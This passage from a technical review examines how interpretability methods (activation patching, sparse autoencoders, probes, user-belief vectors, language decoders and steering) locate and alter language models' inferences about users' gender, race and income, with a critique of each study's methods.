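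The score also covers only the first token. In the researchers' email example, the two responses differ at that token because only one begins by offering help. A layer could strongly affect this opening while having little effect on the formality of the email that follows.

### Why the studies point to different layers

| Experiment | Part replaced | Position | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
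| "The nurse said that", GPT-2 | Neurons | Job title | Word embeddings and first layer |
| "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", GPT-2 | Attention weights | Final pronoun | Layers 4 and 5 of 12 |
| Patient gender, OLMo-7B | MLP output | Disease name | Layer 18 |
| Patient race, OLMo-7B | MLP output | Several tokens | Layers 4 and 18 to 20 |
| Gendered phrasing, Llama-3.2-3B | Layer activations | Not stated | Layers 0 to 7 of 28 |

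Many of these results are compatible because they describe different steps in the same process. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) found two of these steps in one experiment, which patched activations in models answering questions under an assigned identity. The largest effects came from MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11. The paper hypothesizes that the early MLP layers add associations at the word naming the identity, and that attention heads in the middle layers then carry these associations to later positions.

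The two GPT-2 results fit this account. Replacing neurons at "nurse" changes the word's associations, which arise in the earliest layers. Changing the attention from "she" affects how the model connects the pronoun with an earlier person, which happens in later layers. A researcher would have located gender bias in the early layers after testing only neurons, or in the middle layers after testing only attention.

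Which layers matter also depends on the task. A single word such as "nurse" can carry its associations from the start, whereas a style of phrasing is spread over many words, and the model has to combine five cues from five turns before it names a film. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* points out that altering different words in the same sentence lets researchers trace different information, so the layers they find can differ too.

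Finally, the studies differ in what they measure. Ahsan and colleagues measured the probability of one word, "Male". The other two recent studies compared whole distributions over the next token, where a change in tone or format counts as much as a change in content.

### Copying the answer or copying the prompt

Some layers get a high score in any patching experiment, even if the cue is something like the user's favourite colour. After the last layer's attention block, the last token can receive no more information from other positions, so copying in its activation from the cued run at that point must reproduce the cued output exactly. The divergence is then 0 and the NIE is 1.

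The layers just before the last one also tend to score well, because few attention blocks remain that could reintroduce information from the neutral conversation. By this depth the activation already contains most of the answer, so the patch largely copies the answer.

At the input end of the network, the problem comes from patching all positions together. Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only the tokens and their order, so replacing it at every position is the same as giving the model the other prompt, and the NIE is again 1.

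At the last token, researchers can learn more from where the score rises. The score starts near 0, since both prompts end with the same token, and must end at 1. A steep increase between two layers suggests that attention is bringing in the cue there. Researchers can also copy only what a single attention or MLP block adds to the stream, in which case the score may not reach 1 at the end.

Yan and colleagues' ranking of layers is vulnerable to answer copying. They replaced the full residual stream at the last token, which at the final layer makes the patched output identical to the output it is compared with. The final layer must therefore tie for first in every condition and every model. They do not list the layers they chose, but the top ten by this score probably skew toward the later layers. Using another divergence measure would not reveal the problem, because every such measure is 0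 when the two outputs are identical.

The correlations are also harder to interpret if many of the ten layers are late, because s then partly measures how much the model's state differs just before it names a film, and such differences should track differences in the films. The correlations would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence of where the behaviour arises than they seem. Repeating them at low-scoring layers would show how much selecting the layers adds.

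Ahsan and colleagues' search for patient gender avoids both problems. They changed only the MLP output at the disease's name, in the middle of the network, and later attention heads had to carry the effect to the answer. The race results at layer 4 are less clear, because an early patch from the word "Hispanic" may do much the same as writing the word into the prompt. In the depression test, they patched the last token, but "The patient is Male" contains no answer about depression that the patch could copy. The patch could still copy the word "Male", so the 95% success rate in assigning gender is weaker evidence than the change in predicted risk.

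Van Koevering and Field do not state which positions they patched. If they replaced all of them, copying the prompt would be enough to produce the high values in the first layers. The paired prompts also differ in length, which could further disrupt the output.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how models that accept speech use a speaker's tone of voice, includes controls for some of this. Patching the answer position in layer 1 had almost no effect, so replacing an activation does not by itself change the output. This control can't rule out that a patch in a late layer copies the answer, though, because the answer position has collected hardly any information by layer 1. Patching all positions at the chosen layer did change the output, but inconsistently and sometimes in the wrong direction.

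### Choosing the best of 32 layers

Testing every layer and reporting the best one also risks false positives. Robbani shows how serious this can be in experiments where Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of demographic groups. One layer at a time, Robbani copied the outputs of all 32 attention heads from one group's prompt to another's, at the token that names the group. Copying at this token avoids both kinds of copying described above.

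Robbani tested six combinations of attributes, such as age with political party. Each combination had 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair, giving 240 results. When these were treated as independent, the strongest layer ranged from layer 1 to layer 15, depending on the combination. Four of the six effects remained significant after correction for testing 32 layers.

But the 20 questions for a pair all involve the same two groups, so they are not independent. When Robbani treated each pair as one observation, none of the six effects remained significant after the correction. For example, the layer for race and religion changed from layer 1 (p = 0.0005) to layer 8 (p = 0.122).

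Fixing the layer in advance gave a clearer result. Robbani had already identified layer 11, where one head's distances between groups matched real survey answers unusually well. Patching all the heads in that layer had a significant effect for race combined with political ideology (p = 0.002), the only combination that remained significant after correction. The patch produced 42% of the change caused by replacing the whole identity in the prompt.

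Patching only the head that had drawn attention to layer 11 never produced a significant shift toward the intended group's real answers. For race combined with religion, patching it moved predictions away from those answers, and did worse than patching randomly chosen heads in all 12 pairs.

### Whether patching finds the best place to intervene

Hase and colleagues tested the assumption that a model should be edited at the layer where patching has the largest effect. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reproduces correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of patching in which the altered run has random noise added to the subject of the sentence, such as "Space Needle". They then used the editing method ROME to change the weights of one MLP layer so that the model would output a false statement instead.

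Patching did not predict where the edits worked. At layer 6, which the editing method usually targets, the correlation between a fact's patching effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

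They suggest this happens because information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. Patching shows where a particular run carries the information, but that may not be where a change would be most effective.

The experiments used short factual sentences and permanent changes to the weights, so they do not settle what happens when researchers change activations to steer how a model treats its users. They are still a good reason to try several layers, including some that patching ranked low, and to compare the results on new conversations. In their work on patient gender, Ahsan and colleagues used more closely matched methods for finding the layer and changing the output, because they chose layer 18 with the same kind of patch that they later used to change the descriptions. For the depression test they changed both the component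 and the position, so they had to check the layer again.

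## Searching for sparse features and learning a user vector

Patching a whole activation can identify a layer but not a direction in that layer's activations. A probe gives a direction, but only for an attribute that researchers have chosen and labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features without labels, and researchers then look for a demographic feature among them. Other methods still start from a chosen attribute but take their labels from the model's own answers about its user.

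### How a sparse autoencoder works

Because the directions for different concepts overlap, it is hard to isolate a single attribute such as a user's writing style, the subject of *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

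Here x is the activation, z is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoders in the studies below use about 16,000 features to represent activations of 2,304 to 3,840 numbers.

To train an autoencoder, researchers record activations from a large amount of text and adjust the weights to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Versions differ in how they enforce sparsity, but all aim for an accurate reconstruction in which only a few units are active for any input, as *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) describes.

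Each column of W_d is one feature's direction in activation space. If feature r has direction d_r and activation 3, it contributes 3d_r to the reconstruction. Ablating the feature sets its activation to zero, which subtracts 3d_r. Amplifying it adds more of d_r.

Ablating a feature removes only that feature's contribution to an activation, whereas ablating a direction removes the activation's entire component along that direction. If a race feature is inactive at some position, setting it to zero changes nothing there, even if the activation carries information about race in another form. The search also can't find anything that the reconstruction leaves out.

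### Finding a feature for Black patients

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched for a race feature in Google's open-weight models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as Black or white. For each summary, they passed each token's middle-layer activation through a sparse autoencoder and kept each feature's highest value. They then trained a logistic regression to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and chose the feature with the largest weight.

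In both models, the description of this feature referred to African American ethnicity. On its own, the feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Only 4.3% of the summaries mention race. The passages with the highest activations also include some that mention conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and others that mention cocaine, incarceration, gunshot wounds or an altercation with the police.

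Published feature descriptions can be misleading. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, describes one in Gemma-2-2B as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes this feature was active in passages about replacing heart valves. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama-3.1-70B write new descriptions, based on the clinical passages that activated each feature most and others that did not activate it. Anyone who searches a catalogue for "gender" or "race" should check what activates the features they find in their own data.

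To test whether the feature affects answers, the researchers amplified it:

z_r(new) = z_r + α · z_max

where z_max is the highest activation of any feature for that input and α sets the strength. They asked the models whether patients in 500 hospital summaries were at risk of becoming belligerent. Amplification raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 points in the 9B model. Features associated with white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

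The size of the increase is not very informative, because the researchers chose α partly by how often it produced a "yes". The comparison with the white-associated features is more useful, but it does not isolate race. The amplified feature also responds to gunshot wounds and police altercations, so amplifying it may add associations with violence as well as race. Amplifying it did make the models describe patients as Black, in every answer from the 2B model and 78% of those from the 9B model.

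### Vignettes and clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace next ablated the feature while the models wrote short descriptions, or vignettes, of patients with a given condition. They compared this with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The numbers are the share of vignettes with a Black patient, out of 500 per condition:

| Condition | Model | No intervention | Instruction | Feature ablated |
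|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Gemma-2-2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ablation lowered the share more than the instruction did in all three cases, but the researchers had chosen conditions that strongly activated the feature, which favoured ablation. Replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction can also change the output by itself. Running the model with the autoencoder but without ablating anything would show how much of the drop comes from the feature.

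The results were much weaker when the models assessed real patients. The researchers took clinical notes that did not state the diagnosis in question, inserted the patient's race to make a Black and a white version of each, and asked whether the patient was at risk. They also used 100 invented cases in which the model had to decide whether to give pain medication. For each version, they subtracted the model's raw score for "no" from its raw score for "yes", before the model converted these scores into probabilities. The difference between the Black and white versions was statistically significant in all five combinations of task and model.

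This time they ablated seven race-related features in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. The gap fell from 0.51 to about 0.46 for uterine fibroids and from 0.18 to about 0.15 for high blood pressure in pregnancy. It did not change in the other three combinations. Ablating features in five layers at once worked no better. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five combinations, but overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

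The paper also reports that ablation changed the models' overall preference for "yes" or "no" by at most 2.9%. This is a poor measure of bias reduction because, if a model strongly prefers "yes" for both groups, removing the entire racial gap may change that preference by only a few percent. The gap itself is a better measure, and it also improved little.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be localised in simple tasks but mixed with clinical concepts in complex ones. Alternatively, attention may have copied information about race to later positions before the middle layer, in a form that does not activate the race features. Ablation would then miss the copied information, and repeating the ablation in later layers might not help. Both explanations concern patients described in a text, and nobody has run the same test on the race of a chatbot's user.

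### Choosing features by their effect

A feature that is active whenever a group is mentioned may have little influence on the answer. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of choosing features in Gemma-2-9B. *Correlation* selects features whose activation goes with a demographic label. *Attribution* estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's next word:

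effect of f = log p(word | f unchanged) − log p(word | f = 0)

Calculating this exactly would require a separate run for every feature, so they approximated it with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes.

The researchers gave the model lists of eight names or occupations and asked it to assign a gender or race to each. Other lists paired occupations with levels of education. The researchers ranked the features in each layer by attribution or correlation and took the top 100. Attribution worked better for gender and race. In one example, ablating features chosen for matching names to genders reduced measured gender bias about occupations by 6%, and the model still recognised the gender of names about as well as before. Correlation worked better for education, where ablating the features chosen by attribution increased the bias.

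The measure of bias, which compares the model's predicted labels with an equal split between groups, is a weakness. If researchers calculate it over all occupations together, as the formula suggests, a model that calls every nurse female and every engineer male could get a perfect score. The result shows that removing many features need not destroy a model's ability to recognise demographics, but it is weaker evidence that stereotypes about particular jobs became less common.

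### The credit study that found no race feature

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically white. The model approved about 27% of each group. But steering with the average difference between the two groups' activations changed many decisions, so the model's activations contained a difference that could affect its decisions.

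The researchers looked for this difference with autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They estimated how much each feature's activation differed between Black and white names after controlling for credit score, income, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and county. None of the features with the largest differences were recognisably related to race.

Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations:

- The model may distribute the information over many features, so that no single feature stands for race.
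- The autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may be too small to have a separate feature for it.

If a larger autoencoder produced a clear race feature, the first autoencoders were probably too small, but if it did not, distributed encoding would become more likely.

The null result does not show that Gemma-3-12B lacks a race feature, because details of the search could also explain it. At layer 24, the average difference between the groups was only about 1% of the size of a typical activation, so an imperfect reconstruction could lose it. Ranking by the size of the difference also favours features with generally high activations over features that differ slightly but consistently. And if the researchers used activations from the end of the prompt, as in their other measurements, they could have missed a feature that is active only at the name. Ahsan and Wallace avoided this problem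 by taking each feature's highest value over all tokens.

### Race and ethnicity in individual neurons

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) found signs of distributed encoding in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They examined MLP neurons rather than autoencoder features. They trained probes for race and ethnicity, then searched the last four layers for neurons that write to the residual stream in a direction similar to the probe's. They then checked which words each neuron makes more likely.

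The neurons covered different aspects of an identity. In Llama, one neuron associated with Asian identity favoured "China" and "Beijing", while another favoured surnames such as "Huang" and "Wang". Probes trained on explicit mentions of race in clinical notes and probes trained on indirect cues (a patient's language or country) also pointed to different words. For white patients, the indirect probes pointed to "Russia" and "Moscow", probably because Russian was the most common language among them in the data. The neurons for direct and indirect cues overlapped only partly, so a search based on stated race would miss some neurons that respond to indirect cues.

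The researchers then asked the models to infer from the indirect cues whether each patient was white, Black or Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. To correct each model's most common error, the researchers forced the neurons for the wrongly predicted group to strongly negative values. When they used the neurons for explicit mentions at the mildest setting, the correct answer replaced the error in all cases for Qwen, 75% for Mistral and about 80% for Llama. The neurons for indirect cues had less effect and left some of the original errors in place.

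This success shows that the neurons affect the stated label, but not that they affect how the model infers race. The neurons are near the output, and the researchers selected them because they promote words such as "Asian". Suppressing them may simply stop the model from giving that answer, which leaves only two options, one of them correct. There were also only 27 such errors for Qwen and 16 for Mistral. The experiment does not settle the question about the credit study either, because an autoencoder could in principle combine several neurons into one feature.

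### Belief self-distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* describes a method that learns a compact vector for everything the model believes about its user, as far as the chosen questions cover it. Training uses two copies of the same language model, whose own weights stay fixed. The "teacher" sees a conversation, while the "student" sees only a question about the user. The method has four steps:

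1. **Elicit the belief.** After a conversation, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their gender or income. They record the probability of each answer letter. They repeat this with different wordings and with the options in a different order, then average the results to get the belief b.
2. **Read.** They take the teacher's activation h at the last token of the conversation, at one layer, and multiply it by a matrix A. This gives the user vector v = A h, which has 128 numbers instead of 4,096.
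3. **Write.** They multiply v by a second matrix, B, and add the result to the student's activation at the same layer: h_student + B v.
4. **Compare.** The student answers the question, which gives a second set of probabilities, b̂. The researchers adjust A and B to minimise KL(b‖b̂), the divergence between the two.

The student does not receive the conversation, so it can match the belief for a particular user only if v contains the necessary information. The rank, a limit of 128 numbers, forces A to discard most of the activation. A and B together have about a million numbers, roughly 0.01% of the model's size. The researchers trained them on 50,000 conversations and 13 attributes, five of them demographic.

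Compressing the full activation into the user vector lost little of the information that probes could use. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes that predicted the model's beliefs reached a macro F1 of 0.67 from the user vector and 0.70 from the full activation. The losses for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were similar.

The beliefs themselves are less certain. Answers to individual versions of a question matched the majority answer only 72% to 78% of the time on average. The gender question offered "male", "female" and "non-binary" but no "unknown" option, so the method assigns a gender even to users who have given no sign of one. The average user vector in all three models corresponded to a male, European, middle-income user, though with low confidence.

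### Changing the answer with the user vector

To change a belief from "male" to "female", Holmov and colleagues subtracted the average user vector for "male" from the one for "female". They scaled the difference to a fixed length, passed it through B and added it to the model's activation. They did the same with ordinary activations, without A and B, and with random vectors of equal size. The *flip rate* is the share of multiple-choice answers that changed to the target:

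| Model | User vector | Ordinary activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The advantage over ordinary activations is 57 percentage points for Llama, but only 13 for Qwen and 23 for OLMo. For Qwen, a random vector already changed more than a quarter of the answers. These are also best-case results, because the researchers tried several intervention strengths and reported the one with the highest flip rate among those at which no more than 15% of answers became unreadable. The strongest interventions on Llama and OLMo were about twice as large as a typical activation.

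The matrix B accounts for much of the effect. Holmov and colleagues kept the user vector but replaced B with a random matrix of the same kind. The learned matrix did better than the random one on 85 of 86 pairs of values for Llama, 62 for Qwen and 71 for OLMo. So a compact vector is not enough, because the effect also depends on where the method writes it.

Demographics were harder to change than the other attributes. Averaged by attribute, the flip rates for demographics were 79% for Llama, 59% for Qwen and 50% for OLMo, compared with 83%, 68% and 67% for the rest. The user's continent was especially hard to change, with flip rates of 18% for Qwen and 32% for OLMo.

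A more serious limitation is that training and the main test use the same kind of question. Training adjusts A and B until they produce the right answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the flip rate measures how often the answers to such questions change. The ordinary activations had no comparable training, so part of the 57-point advantage for Llama may come from training on the test format. Rotating the options rules out the simplest shortcut, a vector that only means "choose option B", but the vector could still make the model answer "female" when asked about gender without affecting its other advice.

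The paper gives limited evidence from open-ended answers. For demographics, it mainly offers examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes. In a separate experiment, changing the user's inferred intent also changed how often Llama refused requests. A better test for implicit personalization would train the vector on multiple-choice questions, then measure its effect on film recommendations or career advice. It should also check whether other attributes change, since the edits often affected them.

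### Language decoders

Belief self-distillation is limited to a fixed list of attributes, whereas a language decoder can answer open-ended questions. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced this method, training a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce adapted it to models' beliefs about users.

They first generated system prompts that reveal something about a user, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and paired them with questions whose answers should depend on it. The data covered 80 attributes. They kept only the examples where the model's answer matched the intended attribute, which left about 79,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. They then recorded activations only on the tokens of the user's question, so the decoder couldn't read the system prompt directly and had to rely on what attention had carried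 forward from it.

The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. Its input is a row of question marks followed by a question, such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" The researchers replace the activations at the question marks with the recorded ones and train the decoder to give the matching answer. One version inserts activations from a single middle layer at the decoder's first layer. Another inserts each layer's activations at the corresponding decoder layer.

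On PRISM, the decoder identified gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B directly. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, compared with 26% and 6% for two forms of direct question. This suggests that direct questions can become less useful in larger models. But 47% is low, since always guessing the more common gender would probably do at least as well.

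A decoder is also a capable language model with its own stereotypes. If the activations contain traces of "kimchi", the decoder could describe the user as Korean even if the original model had not inferred this. The same problem arises when a probe learns the task itself, but it is harder to rule out with a decoder, which has already learned the association.

Choi and colleagues therefore tested whether activation changes that altered the decoder's answer also altered the model's behaviour. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, then let the original model continue from the adjusted activations. Adjustments that changed the all-layer decoder's answer usually changed the model's behaviour too, but those that changed the single-layer decoder's answer had much less effect on it. The two decoders had read attributes about equally well, so a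 decoder's accuracy does not show whether it has found the information the model uses.

In another test, the researchers increased the activation of small groups of 14, 26 and 8 neurons that influence whether the model assigns a user to France, India or South Korea. As the model's answers moved toward the chosen country, both decoders' answers followed fairly closely. This is better evidence that the decoders track the model's state, because the researchers had found the neurons without using the decoders and had not trained the decoders on such changes.

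Newer tools make these methods easier to try on larger models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) lets users generate written explanations of activations from layer 53 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 41 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) combines a language decoder with sparse features. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts, and the decoder has to answer questions from that list. Researchers can then see which concepts an answer about the user relied on, but they still have to work out what each concept means.

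## Steering a model toward a chosen demographic

Once researchers have a direction for a demographic attribute, they can test whether moving activations along it changes the model's answers. The usual method is additive steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

x_new = x + N v

Here x is the activation at a chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector and N is the strength. The model's weights stay the same, and the later layers compute from x_new.

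### Choosing the vector, layers, positions and strength

The simplest steering vector is a difference in means, such as the average activation for female users minus the average for male users. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes this kind of vector as pointing from one value of a concept to another. Researchers can also use the weights of a probe for the target group as the vector.

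The strength N means little without the length of v. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) set N to 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, mainly because Gemma's probe weights were about 100 times smaller. Comparing the length of the added vector, N v, with the length of a typical activation or the usual distance between the groups is more useful.

When several layers are steered, the effect accumulates because the residual stream carries each addition forward. Chen and colleagues (2024) steered ten consecutive layers with a strength of 8. If the vectors have length one and point in the same direction, the additions total 80 units by the last of these layers, not counting any changes the layers make in response.

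The steering changed only the activation at the last input token, and was repeated for every new token until the answer was complete. Earlier positions, which contain the user's words, were left unchanged, so attention heads could still use information from the original cues, which could counteract the steering.

A larger N does not guarantee a larger effect, and the vector may not isolate the attribute, as *FleetPilot* (2026) points out. For example, if the women in the training conversations talk more about clothes, a gender vector may also steer the model toward talking about clothes.

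### Steering LLaMa2Chat-13B

Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each of four attributes, with answers that might depend on the attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers per question, steering the model toward a different group each time. The pairs were female and male, older adult and adolescent, college education and some schooling, and high and low socioeconomic status. They then had GPT-4 choose which answer was more targeted to a named group.

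The researchers chose layers 20 to 29 and a strength of 8 by trying a few questions outside the test set. They compared their control probes, trained at the end of the user's message, with their reading probes, trained after an added sentence about the attribute. Both kinds moved the activations by the same distance.

| Attribute | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
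| Age | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.93 |

GPT-4 chose between two options, so guessing would give 0.5. Guessing would produce even the lowest score, 24 of 30, less than once in 1,000 attempts. General damage to the model cannot explain the scores either, because two equally garbled answers would not help GPT-4 tell the groups apart.

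But the scores don't measure how much steering changed the answers. GPT-4 had no unsteered answer to compare them with, so a success could mean that steering had changed only one of the two answers, or that they differed only in tone. Some questions also practically name a group, such as those about shaving facial hair or staying independent "as I age".

In the published examples, steering changed what the model said as well as its tone. When steered toward a user with little schooling, the model described DNA as "a special book" and added emojis. When asked for three car brands, it recommended Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Audi if steered toward an upper-class user, but gave only general tips about budget and reliability if steered toward a lower-class user.

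In one example, a user in Los Angeles asked how to get to Hawaii. The unsteered model suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights, which is false. A user could not tell that an assumption about their income had produced this answer. This is only one example, and the paper does not report how often steering introduced factual errors.

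Chen and colleagues also steered the model toward high socioeconomic status at increasing strengths, and it recommended increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. This graded response is better evidence that the direction is linked to wealth than a single changed answer would be.

A less accurate probe can be a better source of steering vectors. The reading probes were the more accurate classifiers, but steering with the control probes succeeded on 117 of the 120 questions, compared with 105 for the reading probes. In a plot of age at layer 26, the reading probe's direction moved activations outside the range of ordinary conversations, while the control probe's direction kept them within it, which may explain the difference. The researchers also suggest that the control probes benefited from training on activations from many different user requests.

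### A dashboard for changing the inferred profile

Chen and colleagues used these probes in TalkTuner, a chat interface with a dashboard beside the conversation. The dashboard showed the user's inferred age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with the system's confidence as a percentage. All four began as "unknown". Users could pin an attribute, for instance by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then regenerated its answer with steering.

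Nineteen people used the chat interface to plan a trip, an exercise programme or an outfit for a party. They tried a plain chat window, a version that displayed the profile and one that also let them change it. Sixteen were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting socioeconomic status to low. Three received more detailed answers with gender set to male. One of the women said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

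On average, participants rated the idea of using the controls in future 6.0 out of 7 and the idea of seeing the profile 6.1. Five were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, and seven had privacy concerns.

Averaged over all turns, the profile was also less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). After one woman wrote that she didn't own any dresses, the dashboard classified her as a man with some schooling. With 11 women and 8 men, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

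The study shows that people can use such controls to notice differences that the researchers had not anticipated, such as the shortened trip. It is weaker evidence about how large or common these differences are. Participants knew which setting they had chosen, and no version had a control that secretly did nothing, so their expectations may have influenced what they noticed.

Later research has not settled how inferred attributes affect users. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studied how personalised models affect people over time, instructed its models not to speculate about participants' attributes and identified inferred personalisation as a gap for future work.

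### Steering back to a stated identity

Neplenbroek and colleagues used steering to correct a model's inference about a user who had stated one identity and then discussed interests associated with another group. They added the probe weights for the stated group at ten later layers while measuring the result, but not during the conversation.

The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B after six rounds. The third column shows how often the stated group was the most probable one after an unfinished sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is". The fourth shows how often answers to indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user, mentioned only the stated group.

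| Stated group | Interests associated with | Most probable group, before → after steering | Mentioned in answers, before → after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | Women | 51.2 → 100 | 46.4 → 81.4 |
| Female | Men | 82.4 → 100 | 41.4 → 68.5 |
| Non-binary | Women | 1.6 → 83.6 | 31.5 → 76.1 |
| White | Asian people | 41.6 → 83.2 | 33.7 → 41.8 |
| Hispanic | Black people | 14.0 → 68.8 | 79.2 → 87.0 |

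In all three models, the stated group became the most probable one in more than 77% of conversations, whichever group it was. The rate was only about 69% for a few combinations of a group and a particular interest.

The first measure favours the method because the probes were trained on activations recorded after the same sentence. The indirect questions are a better test, and most of the improvements there are still large. But the researchers only counted keyword mentions of a group. An answer that uses "he" more often is not necessarily better advice for a man, and they did not test whether stereotyped recommendations became less common.

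Steering too strongly made the text incoherent. In one example, a male user had discussed hobbies associated with women, and the researchers asked Gemma for a story about him while steering toward "male". At a strength of 200, the model wrote a coherent story about a man named Michael in his garden. At 500, it produced odd phrases such as "working son", and at the highest strength it endlessly repeated variations of "tells him he will be a".

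The word "son" may come from the probe's training data, which used "a son" as one of the phrases to introduce male users. If so, the vector contains traces of particular words along with anything more general about gender. Steering at excessive strength and reading the output is therefore an easy way to see what else a vector contains.

### Why steering toward "no information" was less reliable

When users had stated no identity, the researchers steered toward the probe's "no information" class instead, hoping to make the model neutral. They report that this generally made answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group more often. But in their detailed results, which cover 36 combinations of model and group, mentions rose in 16, fell in 16 and stayed the same in four.

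The failures were concentrated in Llama, where mentions rose for eight of 12 groups. For example, they rose from 34.3% to 42.0% of answers after Hispanic-associated topics. The largest increase was in OLMo, from 32.5% to 43.8% after Black-associated topics. In Gemma, mentions of the stereotyped gender fell by 5.5 percentage points for women and 7.1 for men.

A likely reason for the difference is that a stated identity gives the model a specific alternative, while "no information" does not. Suppose an activation has a component of 5 along an "Asian" direction, and the "no information" vector has length one and a dot product of −0.1 with that direction. Adding ten units of the vector lowers the component only from 5 to 4. Steering toward "white" would also leave much of that component in place, but it would add a strong signal for another identity. The type of question matters too, because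 a story about a festival "from my culture" has to involve some culture, and the conversation still contains cues for one.

Experiments on other tasks support this explanation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to replace one answer with another by suppressing features linked to the first and amplifying those linked to the second. Interventions on random features removed the original answer about as often but almost never produced the new one. In the set of questions where random features did best, they succeeded in 7.6% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the chosen features. The new answer appeared only when the intervention included features that encode it, and a "no information" vector encodes no answer. Successful redirection is therefore stronger evidence than a suppressed answer, which almost any disruption can cause.

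*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) compared strengthening helpful activations with weakening unhelpful ones in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Strengthening did better on all three reasoning tests, but the difference was large on only one (82.8% correct against 71.6%). *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) suggests that steering away from a concept is harder than steering toward it because examples of the concept cluster together, while everything outside it is much more varied.

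A stated identity also has the advantage of already being in the conversation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering worked well for personality traits but poorly for making a model imitate public figures, where it scored 51.4 compared with 89.1 for a written instruction. It suggests that steering does not easily introduce complex identities that are not already active in the context.

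*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a different explanation. In tests on Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable. A "no information" vector that worked this way would strengthen any stereotyped answer that was already more probable.

This fits only some of the results from Neplenbroek and colleagues. After topics associated with women, steering OLMo toward "no information" raised the share of conversations in which "female" was the most probable gender from 74.4% to 98.8%. But after topics associated with men, the share for "male" fell from 95.2% to 52.0%, although "male" had been even further ahead before steering. Steering toward a stated identity also worked for non-binary users of Gemma, although "non-binary" had almost never been the most probable gender.

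Both of OLMo's changes are away from "male", so its "no information" vector may have a gender component. The dot product between that vector and each group's vector would show directly whether it does. None of the experiments on other tasks used these conversations, so the lack of a specific alternative is still the most plausible explanation, but it hasn't been established.

### Steering a model whose credit decisions look fair

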